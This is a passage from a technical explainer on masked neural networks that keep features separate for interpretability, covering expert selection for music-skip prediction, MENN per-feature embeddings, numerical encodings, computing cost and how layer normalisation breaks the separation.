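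Their flow keeps the variables in the same order at every step, but stacking steps can still erase zeros, as it does with MADE networks. In the example above, age can influence smoking in one step and smoking can influence heart disease in the next, so the zero between age and heart disease disappears after two steps.

A table of causes can also lack connections that a network needs to infer causes from effects. Suppose flu and pneumonia occur independently and both cause fever. Once a patient has a fever, ruling out flu makes pneumonia more likely, so a network that infers the illnesses from the fever needs a connection between them. *Causal Posterior Estimation* (2025) inverts the causal structure, adds such connections, and derives its masks from the result. It then widens each entry of the table into a block so that every variable has several units.

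Input masks can also enforce a table of which inputs each output may use. *Identification of Nonlinear and Dependent Latent Factor Structure through Clique Search* (2026) hides the forbidden inputs for one output, runs a shared network, and repeats this for every output. Each output can then use all 300 hidden units, whereas weight masks divide the units among the outputs. However, this method needs one pass per output. Chen and colleagues' method computes all outputs in a single pass, which matters most for models that already have to evaluate their network many times per example.

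### One sub-network for each group of inputs

Afchar and Hennequin, who work at the music streaming service Deezer, wanted to interpret skips. A listener who skips a song may dislike it, or may just be browsing. A recommender should treat the two cases differently, so it would help to know whether a prediction was based on the listener's recent behaviour or on the music.

The designer first splits the features into groups, such as recent behaviour, genre and mood, and then lists the combinations of groups that would make a meaningful explanation, for example genre alone or genre with mood. The list has to be short because $n$ features have $2^n$ possible subsets.

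Each subset on the list gets its own sub-network, called an expert, and all the experts are part of one masked network. The first mask blocks features outside an expert's subset from reaching that expert's units. Later masks work on blocks of units and follow the same subset rule as before, so one expert may use another's hidden units if the other's subset lies inside its own. For example, the genre-and-mood expert can use the genre expert's hidden units, but the genre expert can't use those of the genre-and-mood expert.

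During training, gradients would also flow backwards through these shared connections, so training the larger expert would change the smaller one's weights. Afchar and Hennequin therefore block the gradient there. Even without this block, the masks guarantee that the genre expert depends only on genre, but the block also ensures that its weights are trained only for its own predictions.

### Giving the answer to the smallest confident subset

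The method is for yes-or-no predictions. Expert $i$ outputs a number $F_i$ between −1 and 1, which gives a probability of yes, $f_i=(F_i+1)/2$, and a confidence, $g_i=|F_i|$. An output of 0 means a probability of 50% and zero confidence.

Afchar and Hennequin then build up a selection weight $\alpha_i$ for each expert, starting from the smallest subsets. If no other subset on the list lies inside $S_i$, the weight is just the confidence, $\alpha_i=g_i$. Otherwise it is

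$$\alpha_i=g_i\prod_{S_j\subsetneq S_i}(1-g_j),$$

so a larger expert gets a high weight only if the smaller ones inside it are unsure. The prediction is the weighted average $\sum_i\alpha_if_i\,/\sum_i\alpha_i$.

Suppose there is an expert for age, one for blood pressure and one for both, with outputs of 0.9, −0.1 and 0.8. The weights are 0.9, 0.1 and $0.8\times0.1\times0.9=0.072$. The age expert has 84% of the total weight, and the prediction is a 90% chance of yes. If the age expert's output were 0.05 instead, the joint expert's weight would rise to $0.8\times0.95\times0.9=0.684$, or 82% of the total.

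The weakness of this design is that the age expert's confidence depends only on age. It is the same for two 67-year-old patients, even if one has a blood pressure that should change the answer.

The training data show the right answer for each example but not which subset should provide it. Afchar and Hennequin treat the subset as a hidden variable and use generalised expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

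- Compute $\alpha_i$ for every example and expert with the current network.
- Hold those values fixed and take one gradient step to reduce $\sum_i\alpha_i\,\ell(y,f_i)$, where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

Ordinary expectation-maximisation would minimise the loss completely before updating the weights, which is impractical for a neural network. When the age expert is confident about an example, that example has little effect on the training of the joint expert, which specialises in the rest. All the experts train at once, whereas earlier methods trained the single-feature functions first, froze them, and then added pairs.

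A toy problem with two features shows the intended behaviour. The data form four clusters, placed like the compass points on a map. East and north are labelled yes, and west and south are labelled no, so $x_1$ alone separates east from west and $x_2$ alone separates north from south. The $x_1$ expert should give uncertain predictions in the middle of its axis, where north and south overlap, and the $x_2$ expert should do the same where east and west overlap. An expert with both features could classify all four clusters, but the selection weights should leave it unused.

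Afchar and Hennequin use a four-cluster problem like this only as an illustration. To test a trained network, they added four outer clusters that neither feature can separate alone. A network with two hidden layers and 16 units per expert in each layer classified almost every point correctly. It assigned the inner clusters to the single-feature experts and the outer clusters to the joint expert, as intended.

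### Results on films and music

On real data, they compared the masked experts with unrestricted networks of the same kind. The film task used a million MovieLens ratings. Its score is how often a film the user had rated ranked in the top 10 when mixed with 100 random films. For the skip tasks, a transformer (the architecture behind most language models) received the first half of a listening session and predicted the skips in the second half.

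| Task | Simple comparison | Unrestricted network | Masked experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, top-10 hits | 38.6% | 71.5% | 67.8% |
| Spotify skips, accuracy | 63.0% | 72.2% | 70.9% |
| Deezer skips, accuracy | 70.1% | 78.9% | 77.7% |

The simple baseline for MovieLens uses only general descriptions of users and films. For Spotify, it predicts that listeners will repeat their last action, and for Deezer, it uses the average skip rate so far. Afchar and Hennequin describe the masked results as close to the unrestricted ones. On both skip tasks, though, the masked network lost about a seventh of the unrestricted network's gain over the baseline. Some of the loss on Deezer may be due to network size, since the masked network had hidden layers of 128 units and the unrestricted one had 256.

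The advantage of this design is that it shows which inputs each prediction came from. Most skip predictions went to the expert that uses only the listener's recent interactions, so most skips reveal little about taste. About a quarter of those in the Spotify data went to experts that use track information and ignore the earlier skips. In one Deezer session, a Malaysian pop song appeared among rock songs, and the weight moved to an expert based on musical features. On MovieLens, 66% of the items went to experts that use general descriptions of the user, the film or both, such as age range or genre. The rest needed learned vectors for the particular user and film.

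These attributions look sensible, but nobody knows the true reason for a skip. Afchar, Hennequin and Guigue (2021), in *Towards Rigorous Interpretations*, therefore generated 1,000 artificial tasks in which the smallest sufficient subset for each point was known and could contain several features. The selection rule found exactly the right subset 79.7% of the time, compared with 74.3% for sampled Shapley values and 27.4% for the best version of LIME. The test gave these methods the exact probability of a yes for any subset of features, so it is good evidence for the rule but little evidence that trained experts can supply the confidences the rule needs.

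### What stays hidden inside a group

Each expert is still an ordinary network that mixes all the features in its subset. If a prediction comes from the expert for laboratory results, a doctor can rule out the patient's history as its source, but can't tell whether potassium or creatinine drove it, or in which direction. Applying SHAP to that expert would bring back the problems of post-hoc explanation, though there would be fewer features to confuse with one another.

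Naming the features a prediction depends on doesn't show how they combine. Afchar and colleagues point out that their definition of dependence doesn't distinguish $x_1+x_2$ from $x_1x_2$. Both use the same two features, but the features interact only in the product. The explanation must also be one of the subsets the designer listed. If a prediction depends only on genre and recent behaviour, but the only listed subset containing both also includes mood, the explanation will include mood.

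*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) lets the network choose its own groups. The paper first shows why groups are necessary, using the product $x_1x_2$ with both features equal to 1, compared with an input of zeros. Adding either feature alone changes nothing, and adding both raises the output by 1. If the features have separate contributions $a_1$ and $a_2$, the errors in these three cases are $|a_1|$, $|a_2|$ and $|1-a_1-a_2|$, which add up to at least 1. A single contribution of 1 for the pair makes all three errors zero. The paper proves that one group per term is enough for any polynomial. It also calculates that, in its examples, the smallest possible total error for separate features grows exponentially with the number of features $d$. However, that total is a sum over all $2^d$ subsets, so it would grow exponentially even if the average error per subset stayed the same.

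Their system picks up to 20 groups for each example, each with 20% of the features, and uses an input mask to run an existing network on each group. This is flexible but takes a lot of computation. On a version of the ImageNet photograph collection, the original network's error rate was 9.7% and the grouped version's was 26.7%, the lowest of the self-explaining models they tested.

When groups are chosen per example, the part that picks them receives the whole image, so it could also encode the answer in its choice of pixels. Fixed weight masks don't have this problem. To check for it, You and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the label from the masks alone. Its accuracy was no better than chance (0.1%) on their own method's masks, but 13.4% on those from one rival method.

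*Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) uses several kinds of data, such as images and text. The model has an expert for the information unique to each kind, one for the information they share and one for the information that emerges only when they are combined. All the experts draw on the same encoded features, so these roles are not guaranteed the way they would be if connections were deleted. The paper studies what happens to explanations when the experts overlap. With weight masks, a designer can make the groups of features as small as the explanation requires, down to a single feature each.

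## Building a separate embedding for each feature

MENN puts each feature in its own group. Each feature has its own hidden units in every layer and its own block of outputs, which is its embedding. The doctoral thesis *Forecasting Tasks from Electronic Health Record Data* (Ketenci, 2025) gives the revised description. The designer doesn't need to supply a table of dependences, because every feature is treated the same way. The number of features $d$ and the layer widths determine all the masks.

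### The mask algorithm

Let $h_k$ be the number of units in layer $k$, and let $e_k$ be $h_k/d$ rounded to the nearest whole number.

- The first mask connects feature 1 to the first $e_1$ hidden units, feature 2 to the next $e_1$, and so on. The last feature gets whatever units remain.
- Each later mask divides the new layer's units between the features in the same way. It then connects every unit that belongs to feature $i$ to exactly those units in the previous layer that feature $i$ already reaches.
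- The width of the last layer must be a multiple of $d$, so every feature gets the same number of outputs, $h_L/d$. This is the dimension of the embeddings.

The algorithm multiplies the masks it has built so far, and the positive entries in row $i$ of the product mark the units that feature $i$ already reaches. It replaces each of these entries with 1 and uses the resulting row as the new mask's column for each of feature $i$'s units.

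The first mask connects each hidden unit to a single input feature, and later masks connect each unit only to earlier units with the same feature. No unit can therefore depend on more than one feature.

Ketenci works through an example with three features, three hidden layers of ten units, and six outputs, which makes two outputs per feature. Call the features age, blood pressure and heart rate. Ten divided by three rounds to 3, so age and blood pressure get three units in each hidden layer and heart rate gets the remaining four. The row for age in the first mask is

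$$(1,1,1,0,0,0,0,0,0,0).$$

The copying rule transposes this row and uses it as each of the first three columns of $M_2$, which belong to age's units in the second hidden layer. Each of those units receives input only from age's three units in the first hidden layer. In the product $M_1M_2$, the row for age is $(3,3,3,0,\dots,0)$. Its positive entries are in the same places as in $M_1$, so $M_3$ is the same as $M_2$.

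Writing $J_{a\times b}$ for a block of ones with $a$ rows and $b$ columns, the masks are

$$M_1=\begin{pmatrix}J_{1\times3}&0&0\\0&J_{1\times3}&0\\0&0&J_{1\times4}\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_2=M_3=\begin{pmatrix}J_{3\times3}&0&0\\0&J_{3\times3}&0\\0&0&J_{4\times4}\end{pmatrix},\qquad M_4=\begin{pmatrix}J_{3\times2}&0&0\\0&J_{3\times2}&0\\0&0&J_{4\times2}\end{pmatrix},$$

and the path-count matrix is

$$P=M_1M_2M_3M_4=\begin{pmatrix}27J_{1\times2}&0&0\\0&27J_{1\times2}&0\\0&0&64J_{1\times2}\end{pmatrix},$$

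where $27J_{1\times2}$ is the pair of entries $(27,27)$.

A path from age to one of its outputs has a choice of three units in each of three hidden layers, which gives $3\times3\times3=27$ paths. Heart rate has $4\times4\times4=64$. Outputs 1 and 2 are the embedding of age, 3 and 4 that of blood pressure, and 5 and 6 that of heart rate. (The thesis says at one point that output 3 depends on the third feature, but the matrix shows that this is a slip.)

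Without masks, the four weight matrices would have $30+100+100+60=290$ weights. The masks keep $10+34+34+20=98$, about a third. When the units in every layer are divided equally among the $d$ features, the masks keep exactly $1/d$ of the weights.

### One network or several small ones?

All the masks in the example have the same shape, with blocks of ones along the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The masked weight matrices have that shape too:

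$$W_k=\begin{pmatrix}W_k^{(1)}&&\\&\ddots&\\&&W_k^{(d)}\end{pmatrix}.$$

Split the row of numbers $z_k$ into the corresponding pieces, one per feature. Multiplying by $W_k$ then acts on each piece separately, and the activation function acts on each unit separately, so

$$z_k^{(j)}=\mathrm{act}_k\big(z_{k-1}^{(j)}\,W_k^{(j)}\big),\qquad z_0^{(j)}=x_j.$$

This is the formula for an ordinary small network whose only input is $x_j$. The masked network in the example is therefore three small networks side by side. The networks for age and blood pressure each have layers of 1, 3, 3, 3 and 2 units, with 27 weights. The network for heart rate has layers of 1, 4, 4, 4 and 2 units, with 44 weights. Shuffling the units within a hidden layer would hide the blocks without changing the function.

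A masked network can therefore compute only what $d$ separate networks could. The masks let it compute all the embeddings in parallel instead of looping over the features, which is the reason Ketenci gives for using them.

The small networks do not learn independently, though. During training, the gradient for the age network's weights comes back through later layers that also receive the other embeddings. If blood pressure already explains most of the risk that comes with age, the age embedding may develop differently than it would have alone. After training, two patients aged 67 get the same age embedding whatever their other features, but the function that produces it was learned from the whole dataset, including those other features.

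### When the units do not divide evenly

In the example, heart rate gets a larger network than age only because it is the last column of the table. Reordering the columns would give the extra units to another feature.

An extra unit per layer is harmless, but rounding can cause much bigger differences. With 100 features and 140 hidden units, 1.4 units per feature rounds down to 1, so the first 99 features get one unit each and the last one gets 41. Rounding up is worse. With 93 features and 150 hidden units, 1.61 rounds up to 2, so the first 75 features use up the whole layer and the other 18 get no units, which would make their embeddings constant. Even before training, the path-count matrix would have a row of zeros for each of those 18 features.

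In practice, Ketenci rounds up or down at random instead of to the nearest whole number, and points out that distributing the units more equally makes the path counts more uniform. Suppose age gets a fourth unit in the first hidden layer, blood pressure in the second and heart rate in the third. All the path counts are then $4\times3\times3=36$, and the masks keep 96 weights.

Random rounding alone can assign more units than a layer has. For example, three features that all round up would need 12 units in a layer of ten. A safer method is to give every feature $h_k/d$ units, rounded down, and hand out the leftover units one at a time, starting with a different feature in each layer. With 93 features and 150 units, 57 features would get two units and 36 would get one. The greedy algorithm of Chen and colleagues would divide units less evenly. Given a table that allows each of three features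 two outputs, it would divide ten hidden units 4, 4 and 2.

### What several numbers can do that one cannot

An embedding that represents a patient's temperature with two or fifty numbers can't contain more information about the temperature than the original number does, but it changes how easily later layers can use that information.

As the feature runs through its range, its embedding moves through space and traces a curve. *TorchCurves* (2026), which describes a software library for learning such functions, treats embeddings of numbers in this way, with each component a weighted sum of polynomials. Take body temperature $t$ in degrees Celsius and the embedding

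$$\mathrm{emb}(t)=\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(37-t),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(t-37)\big).$$

A temperature of 35 becomes $(2,0)$, 37 becomes $(0,0)$ and 40 becomes $(0,3)$. As the temperature rises, the point moves along the first axis to the origin, then away from it along the second.

A unit in the next layer takes a weighted sum of the components, and different units can use different weights:

| Weights | Result | Value at 35, 37 and 40 |
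|---|---|---|
| $(-1,1)$ | $t-37$, the temperature itself | −2, 0, 3 |
| $(1,1)$ | distance from 37 | 2, 0, 3 |
| $(0,1)$ | fever only | 0, 0, 3 |

With a one-dimensional embedding, every weighted sum would be a stretched or shifted copy of the same function. If that function were the distance from 37 °C, body temperatures of 35 °C and 39 °C would both become 2, and no later layer could distinguish hypothermia from fever. A two-dimensional embedding can avoid this because a curve in two dimensions can bend without passing through the same point twice, so each temperature can keep its own embedding.

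In general, a weighted sum of the coordinates of an $m$-dimensional embedding, plus a constant, combines at most $m+1$ basic functions. Later layers can transform these sums nonlinearly. A one-dimensional embedding that passed the temperature on unchanged would lose no information, but the later layers would have to compute every useful nonlinear function of temperature while also mixing the features.

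Single components of a learned embedding usually have no meaning of their own. If we multiply the embedding of age by an invertible matrix $A$ and the weights applied to it by $A^{-1}$, the components change but every prediction stays the same. A plot of "component 2 of age" is therefore much harder to interpret than a shape function in a GAM.

### More features, fewer hidden units each

At a fixed width, every added feature leaves fewer hidden units for the others. The 2024 version of MENN used four masked layers, with hidden layers of 150 units and 50-dimensional embeddings. Each feature gets 50 units per hidden layer if there are three features, but only three units if there are 50. The number of weights per feature between two hidden layers falls faster, from 2,500 to 9.

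The embedding still has 50 components in both cases, which can make its capacity seem larger than it is. If the last layer has no activation function, all 50 components are weighted sums of the same three hidden units, plus constants, so the curve lies in a three-dimensional slice of the 50-dimensional space. An activation function on the last layer would allow more shapes, but every component would still depend only on those three units.

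With 150 features, each would get only one unit per layer. A chain of single ReLU units can only rise or only fall as its input increases, apart from flat stretches, so a weighted sum of the embedding can't be high at both 35 and 40 degrees and low at 37. Later layers could produce this pattern, but only if the chain keeps the temperatures distinct, and a ReLU that outputs zero for a whole range of temperatures erases the differences between them.

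Ketenci later searched over widths from 100 to 300 and depths from two to five layers. A width of 300 doubles the units per feature compared with the 2024 version, but this helps little when there are hundreds of features. To keep the capacity per feature constant, the width must grow in proportion to $d$, which takes more computation.

### Piecewise-linear and periodic embeddings

*On Embeddings for Numerical Features in Tabular Deep Learning* (Gorishniy, Rubachev and Babenko, 2022) compares several ways to turn a number into a vector other than a learned network. Their framework also requires a separate function for each feature, with its own parameters, but they aimed for accuracy rather than explanation.

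Piecewise-linear encoding divides the range of a feature into $T$ bins with edges $b_0<b_1<\dots<b_T$. There is one component per bin. It is 0 for values below the bin and 1 for values above it, and inside the bin it rises in a straight line:

$$e_t=\frac{x-b_{t-1}}{b_t-b_{t-1}}.$$

With bin edges at 20, 40, 60 and 80, an age of 67 becomes $(1,1,0.35)$, because 67 is 35% of the way from 60 to 80. The first component keeps decreasing below 20 and the last keeps increasing above 80, so an age of 90 becomes $(1,1,1.5)$ and the encoding loses no information. As age rises from 20 to 80, the encoding moves along three edges of a cube, from $(0,0,0)$ through $(1,0,0)$ and $(1,1,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$.

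A weighted sum of these components can have a different slope in each bin, so it can follow any continuous line that bends only at the bin edges. Before training, a program sets the edges either by putting the same number of training examples in each bin or by fitting a small decision tree that predicts the outcome from this one feature and using the tree's thresholds. A masked network could learn the same encoding with two ReLU units per bin, since each component is the difference between two ReLUs. It would have to find the edges by gradient descent, but it could move them to wherever they reduce the loss. The fixed encoding has the advantage that a person can read its components.

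Periodic embeddings use sines and cosines:

$$f(x)=\big(\sin 2\pi c_1x,\dots,\sin 2\pi c_kx,\ \cos 2\pi c_1x,\dots,\cos 2\pi c_kx\big).$$

Each sine-cosine pair places the value on a circle, and the coefficient $c$ determines how fast the point moves around the circle as the value increases. With $c_1=0.01$, age goes around the first circle once every 100 years, and with $c_2=0.1$, it goes around the second once every ten years. Ages 57 and 67 therefore fall on the same point of the second circle but on different points of the first. The second circle is still useful because it places close ages, such as 66 and 67, much farther apart than the first does. Training adjusts the coefficients, but Gorishniy and colleagues found that the spread of the starting values matters a lot and needs tuning.

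### How much the choice of embedding matters

Gorishniy and colleagues tested these embeddings on eleven datasets, most of which suited decision trees better than neural networks. The table gives results for an ordinary network on four of them. The networks in the last two columns have a further linear layer and ReLU for each feature after the encoding. The piecewise-linear bins come from decision trees.

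| Dataset | No embedding | Linear | Linear, then ReLU | Piecewise-linear | Periodic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California house prices, error | 0.495 | 0.475 | 0.471 | 0.439 | 0.467 |
| Gesture phases, accuracy | 63.2% | 63.9% | 64.2% | 64.0% | 67.4% |
| Adult income, accuracy | 85.4% | 85.6% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 87.0% |
| Otto products, accuracy | 81.8% | 82.0% | 81.9% | 81.8% | 81.9% |

When the predictions of several networks were averaged, periodic embeddings improved the ordinary network's average rank from 8.5 to 3.0, where 1 is best. CatBoost, a widely used system of boosted decision trees, had an average rank of 3.6. The best choice varied by dataset, and for Otto the embedding hardly mattered.

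Linear embeddings tended to help, even though they add nothing to what the network can represent, because their weights can be merged into the next layer after training. In a small test, periodic components did not help XGBoost, another system of boosted trees. Embeddings therefore seem to help by making networks easier to train, but Gorishniy and colleagues say that how this works remains to be explained.

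The "Linear, then ReLU" column is the most relevant to MENN because this embedding is a masked network with one layer. Its gains were modest but consistent. Adding a second such layer didn't improve the results enough to justify including it, which is some reason to doubt that MENN needs several layers. Ketenci compared MENN with an ordinary feedforward network, so we can't tell from that comparison whether a piecewise-linear or periodic embedding would work better than MENN.

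Gorishniy and colleagues also tried periodic functions of weighted sums of all the features, which mix the features from the start. These did worse than no embedding on eight of the eleven datasets, better on two and the same on one. They conclude that embedding each feature separately seems to be important. However, this version also kept its coefficients fixed during training, so either difference could explain the result.

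Later models use variations of these embeddings. *TabM* (2024) uses piecewise-linear embeddings with bins based on quantiles. *TabR* (2023) introduced a lighter periodic embedding in which all features share the weights of one linear layer. The embedding of age still has age as its only input, but the shared weights that produce it are learned partly from other features, such as blood pressure.

*From Uniform to Learned Knots* (Kumar, Thielmann and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the later comparisons, compares 14 ways of representing numbers, using three kinds of network and 25 datasets. Most of the 14 are splines, which build a smooth function from polynomial pieces that join at points called knots, and none are periodic embeddings. For classification, piecewise-linear encoding had the best average score with every kind of network and at every size tested (7, 15 and 30 components per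 feature). For regression, no method was best overall.

More components did not always help. In an ordinary network, one kind of spline with learned knots reduced the average regression error from 0.249 with 7 components to 0.228 with 30. In FT-Transformer, which already gives each feature a linear embedding before mixing them, another kind of spline increased the error from 0.245 to 0.303 over the same range. Simply rescaling each number gave 0.247. It therefore makes sense to tune the embedding dimension together with the rest of the network.

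### Categories

Blood group has no natural order, so its embedding is a set of separate points, not a curve. The usual method is an embedding table with one learned vector per category. An equivalent method starts with one-hot coding, which gives each category its own column and puts a 1 in the column for the patient's group and zeros in the others. If the columns are O, A, B and AB, group A is $(0,1,0,0)$. Multiplying this vector by a weight matrix with four rows gives the matrix's second row, so the matrix is an embedding table.

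Ketenci describes MENN as accepting both continuous and discrete inputs. If blood group is encoded as four one-hot columns, it gets a single embedding only when the first mask connects all four columns to the same block of hidden units, so their rows in the mask must be identical. The later masks need no change. If the algorithm treated the four columns as four features, a table with age and blood group would have five embeddings, and blood group would take up four fifths of the hidden units. Each of its four embeddings would have only two possible values, one for yes and one for no.

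Papers that test numerical embeddings encode categories in different ways. Gorishniy and colleagues use one-hot coding for all their neural networks. *Better by Default* (2024) uses it for variables with up eight categories and learned eight-dimensional vectors for variables with more. Kumar and colleagues number the categories and feed in the number for two of their three kinds of network. In a masked network, numbering the blood groups would put them on a curve in an arbitrary order, and a feature with only one or two hidden units might be unable to give groups in the middle of that order their own effect.

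## Computing cost and operations that break the separation

MENN's masked network computes the same embeddings as $d$ small networks, so choosing between the two affects only speed and memory. However, adding a standard component such as layer normalisation may break the separation between embeddings by mixing the features, even though the masks stay the same.

### Three ways to compute the same embeddings

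In a network with 20 features and 8 units per feature, each step from one hidden layer to the next maps 160 units to 160 units.

- A loop runs the 20 small networks one after another. Each multiplies 8 numbers by an 8 × 8 matrix, which takes 64 multiplications, or 1,280 for all the features.
- A masked dense layer multiplies all 160 numbers by a 160 × 160 matrix. This takes 25,600 multiplications, and 24,320 of them are by zero. Ordinary matrix routines don't check for zeros, so they do these too.
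- A grouped layer stores the 20 small matrices as a stack and multiplies each by its own feature's units in one operation. It needs 1,280 multiplications, like the loop.

These counts are per patient. Applying the mask to the weights takes another 25,600 multiplications per training step, regardless of the number of patients in the batch. After training, the program can apply the mask once and store the result.

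The loop does little arithmetic but is slow on a GPU, which gets its speed from doing thousands of calculations at once. An 8 × 8 matrix is too small to use the GPU fully. Starting an operation also takes a few microseconds, whatever its size, and a loop over 20 features and four layers starts at least 80 matrix multiplications, compared with four for each of the other two methods.

The dense form is still fast when the GPU has capacity to spare. For a batch of 1,024 patients, the layer above needs about 26 million multiplications and as many additions. Ketenci and colleagues used an RTX 2080 graphics card, which peaks at roughly ten trillion such operations per second, so the layer could take as little as 5 microseconds, about as long as it takes to start the operation. The grouped layer does a twentieth of the arithmetic, but it reads and writes the same 160 numbers per patient, so it may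 save almost no time.

This changes as the number of features grows, if each feature keeps its 8 units:

| Features | Masked dense layer | Grouped layer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25,600 | 1,280 |
| 200 | 2,560,000 | 12,800 |
| 1,000 | 64,000,000 | 64,000 |

With 1,000 features, the dense layer would take at least 13 milliseconds per batch on the same card. Its weights would take up 256 megabytes, and training would need several times that much memory for the mask, the gradients and the optimiser state.

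The 2024 version of MENN avoids this growth between hidden layers by fixing their width at 150. Most of the computation is then in the last layer, which has 50 outputs per feature. With 50 features, that layer needs 375,000 multiplications in dense form or 7,500 in grouped form, both of which are small for a GPU.

### Is masking efficient?

Ketenci and colleagues use masks to avoid a slow loop over the features. The most relevant timings come from neural additive models, which also run a small network for each feature. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, found that the official code for these models loops over the networks and trains efficiently only with batches much larger than 1,024 examples per GPU. They replaced the loop with grouped convolutions, a standard library operation, using one group per feature. This performed the same computation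 about 2 to 10 times faster, depending on the dataset.

This supports the complaint about loops, although the replacement was a grouped layer, not a masked one. On one GPU, the grouped version made predictions for about 500,000 examples per second with 8 features, 80,000 with 54 and 15,000 with 278. Multiplying each rate by the number of features gives about four million small networks per second in all three cases, so the time per example grows in proportion to $d$.

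A masked version of the same model would scale much worse. The networks had hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units. With 278 features, the masked matrix between the first two hidden layers would have 317 million entries, of which the mask would keep 1.1 million. Radenovic and colleagues also used a text dataset with 146,016 features, for which that matrix would have 87 trillion entries. Even the grouped version processed only 23 examples per second on that dataset.

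*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) handles such datasets by fixing the number of networks, for example at 50 or 500, and learning which features to send to them. Throughput remained good up to 50,000 features. But a network gives a single-feature embedding only if its selection weights are zero for every other feature, and there are far fewer networks than features.

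Masking is probably more efficient than a loop at MENN's size, but less efficient than grouping when there are many features. Its main advantage is that a mask can express MADE's triangular pattern or blocks of different sizes, whereas a standard grouped operation needs equal blocks. With grouping, the programmer would have to pad blocks of 3, 3 and 4 units to 4 each.

Grouping also helps when data are missing. Zero times NaN is NaN, but grouping never multiplies blood pressure by a zero weight to compute an age unit, so a blood pressure stored as NaN affects only the blood pressure embedding.

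After training, a program may not need to keep running the small networks. If a table records age in whole years, for example, the program can compute about 120 age embeddings once and look them up from then on.

### How layer normalisation mixes the features

An operation keeps the features separate if each number it computes for a feature uses only that feature's units and constants that are the same for every patient, such as biases. Activation functions that act on each unit alone meet this condition, including ReLU, ELU and snake, the three tried in the 2024 search over MENN's settings. Softmax does not, because it divides each unit by a sum over all units. Dropout sets random units to zero during training and multiplies the rest by a fixed factor. It keeps the features separate because its random choices don't depend on the patient.

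Layer normalisation keeps the numbers in a network at a manageable scale. For each patient, it computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the units in a layer and replaces each unit with

$$\hat z_i=\frac{z_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose the age units are $(1,3)$ and the blood pressure units are $(2,2)$. The mean of all four units is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so normalization changes the age units to $(-1.41,1.41)$. If the blood pressure units were $(5,5)$ instead, the mean would be 3.5 and the standard deviation 1.66, and the age units would become $(-1.51,-0.30)$. The age embedding therefore changes with blood pressure even when the patient's age is the same.

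This doesn't show up in the path-count matrix because the masks are unchanged. Inserting a square matrix of ones between the masks on either side of the normalisation includes it in the count. The product then has a positive entry for every input-output pair, as long as every feature has units in each layer.

Normalising within each block, using a separate mean and standard deviation for each feature, fixes this problem. The age units $(1,3)$ then become $(-1,1)$ whatever the blood pressure is. But this can destroy information when the blocks are small. Two unequal units always become $(-1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$, apart from the effect of a small constant that libraries add to avoid dividing by zero, so the only information left is which unit was larger. A block with one unit always becomes zero, which erases the feature. The 2024 version has a width of 150, so in a table with 150 columns each feature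 would have one unit and would be erased.

It's unclear whether this problem affected the published MENN results. The 2024 search allowed either no normalisation or layer normalisation, while the search for the ordinary network also allowed batch normalisation. The model was a four-layer masked network followed by a four-layer ordinary one, and the list of settings doesn't specify where the normalisation went. The formula for the masked layers contains only the weights, the mask and the activation function, which suggests that they had none. Layer normalisation would be harmless in the ordinary part because the features have already been mixed. In the masked part, normalising the whole layer would have let every embedding depend on every feature, so replacing the blood pressure embedding would no longer hide blood pressure from the model.

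Afchar and Hennequin list normalisation among the element-wise operations that leave an expert's dependencies unchanged. That is true if each expert is normalised separately, but false for layer normalisation across all the experts. This matters for their skip predictors, which are transformers, because the standard transformer uses layer normalisation throughout. If the normalisation covered all the experts together, the genre expert's prediction would also depend on the listener's recent behaviour.

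### Batch normalisation, skip connections and attention

Batch normalisation keeps the features separate because it computes a mean and standard deviation for each unit across the patients in a batch. During training, an age unit's new value depends on other patients' ages but not on anyone's blood pressure. After training, the program uses stored averages, so each unit is only shifted and scaled by constants. Unlike block normalisation, batch normalisation still works with one unit per feature.

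If all the features share one network, the program may put their values into the same batch. The batch averages then mix features during training, but they are still constants after training.

The same rule applies to other kinds of scaling. Standardizing age with the mean and standard deviation from the training data keeps the features separate. Dividing a patient's whole row by its total or its largest entry mixes the features before they reach the network. A learned scale keeps them separate if it is the same for every patient, but mixes them if another part of the network computes it from all the patient's features.

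A skip connection adds the units of an earlier layer to those of a later one. Afchar and Hennequin also count this as safe, which is true if each unit belongs to the same feature in both layers. MENN's random rounding can violate this condition. Suppose age, blood pressure and a third feature share ten units, in blocks of 4, 3 and 3 in the first hidden layer and 3, 4 and 3 in the second. Unit 4 belongs to age in the first layer and to blood pressure in the second, so a skip connection would add information about age to the blood pressure embedding. Using the same block sizes in every layer prevents this. Alternatively, the skip connection can have its own masked weight matrix.

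Attention replaces each item in a list with a weighted average over the items, with weights computed from the items themselves. If the items are features, as in FT-Transformer, attention mixes them by design. If the items are times, such as hourly measurements of heart rate and blood pressure, attention can keep the features separate. To keep their experts separate, Afchar and Hennequin divide the attention heads (parallel copies of the operation) among the experts and mask the matrices that produce each head's inputs. They also mask the matrix that combines the heads' outputs, which would otherwise mix the experts. With one feature per expert, the heart rate embedding at noon could depend on heart rate at other hours but not on blood pressure.

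### Starting weights

Training starts from random weights, which are usually smaller when a unit has more inputs. ReLU networks commonly use weights with a variance of $2/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs, to keep the typical size of the activations about the same from layer to layer.

A library that ignores the mask will use the wrong $n$. In the example with 20 features, it counts 160 inputs per unit, but the mask keeps only 8. It therefore sets the variance to $2/160=0.0125$ instead of $2/8=0.25$, which makes each unit's weighted sum about $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ times too small. The first layer's sums are too small by the same factor, because the mask keeps only one of each unit's 20 inputs. After four masked layers, the signal from the features is about 400 times too small, and any biases that start at a normal size will be much larger than it. With 50 features, the signal is about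 2,500 times too small.

Setting $n$ for each unit to the number of ones in its column of the mask fixes this, and also handles blocks of different sizes. A grouped layer usually avoids the problem because it stores only the weights the mask keeps, but the library may count inputs incorrectly when the matrices are in a stack.

Layer normalisation would also hide the mistake by scaling the shrunken numbers back up. A search over settings might therefore favour layer normalisation in a masked network when better starting weights would have been enough.

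### A test for leaks

The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a network that should give each feature its own embedding, the derivative of any component of the age embedding with respect to blood pressure must be zero. A programmer can check this in a few lines:

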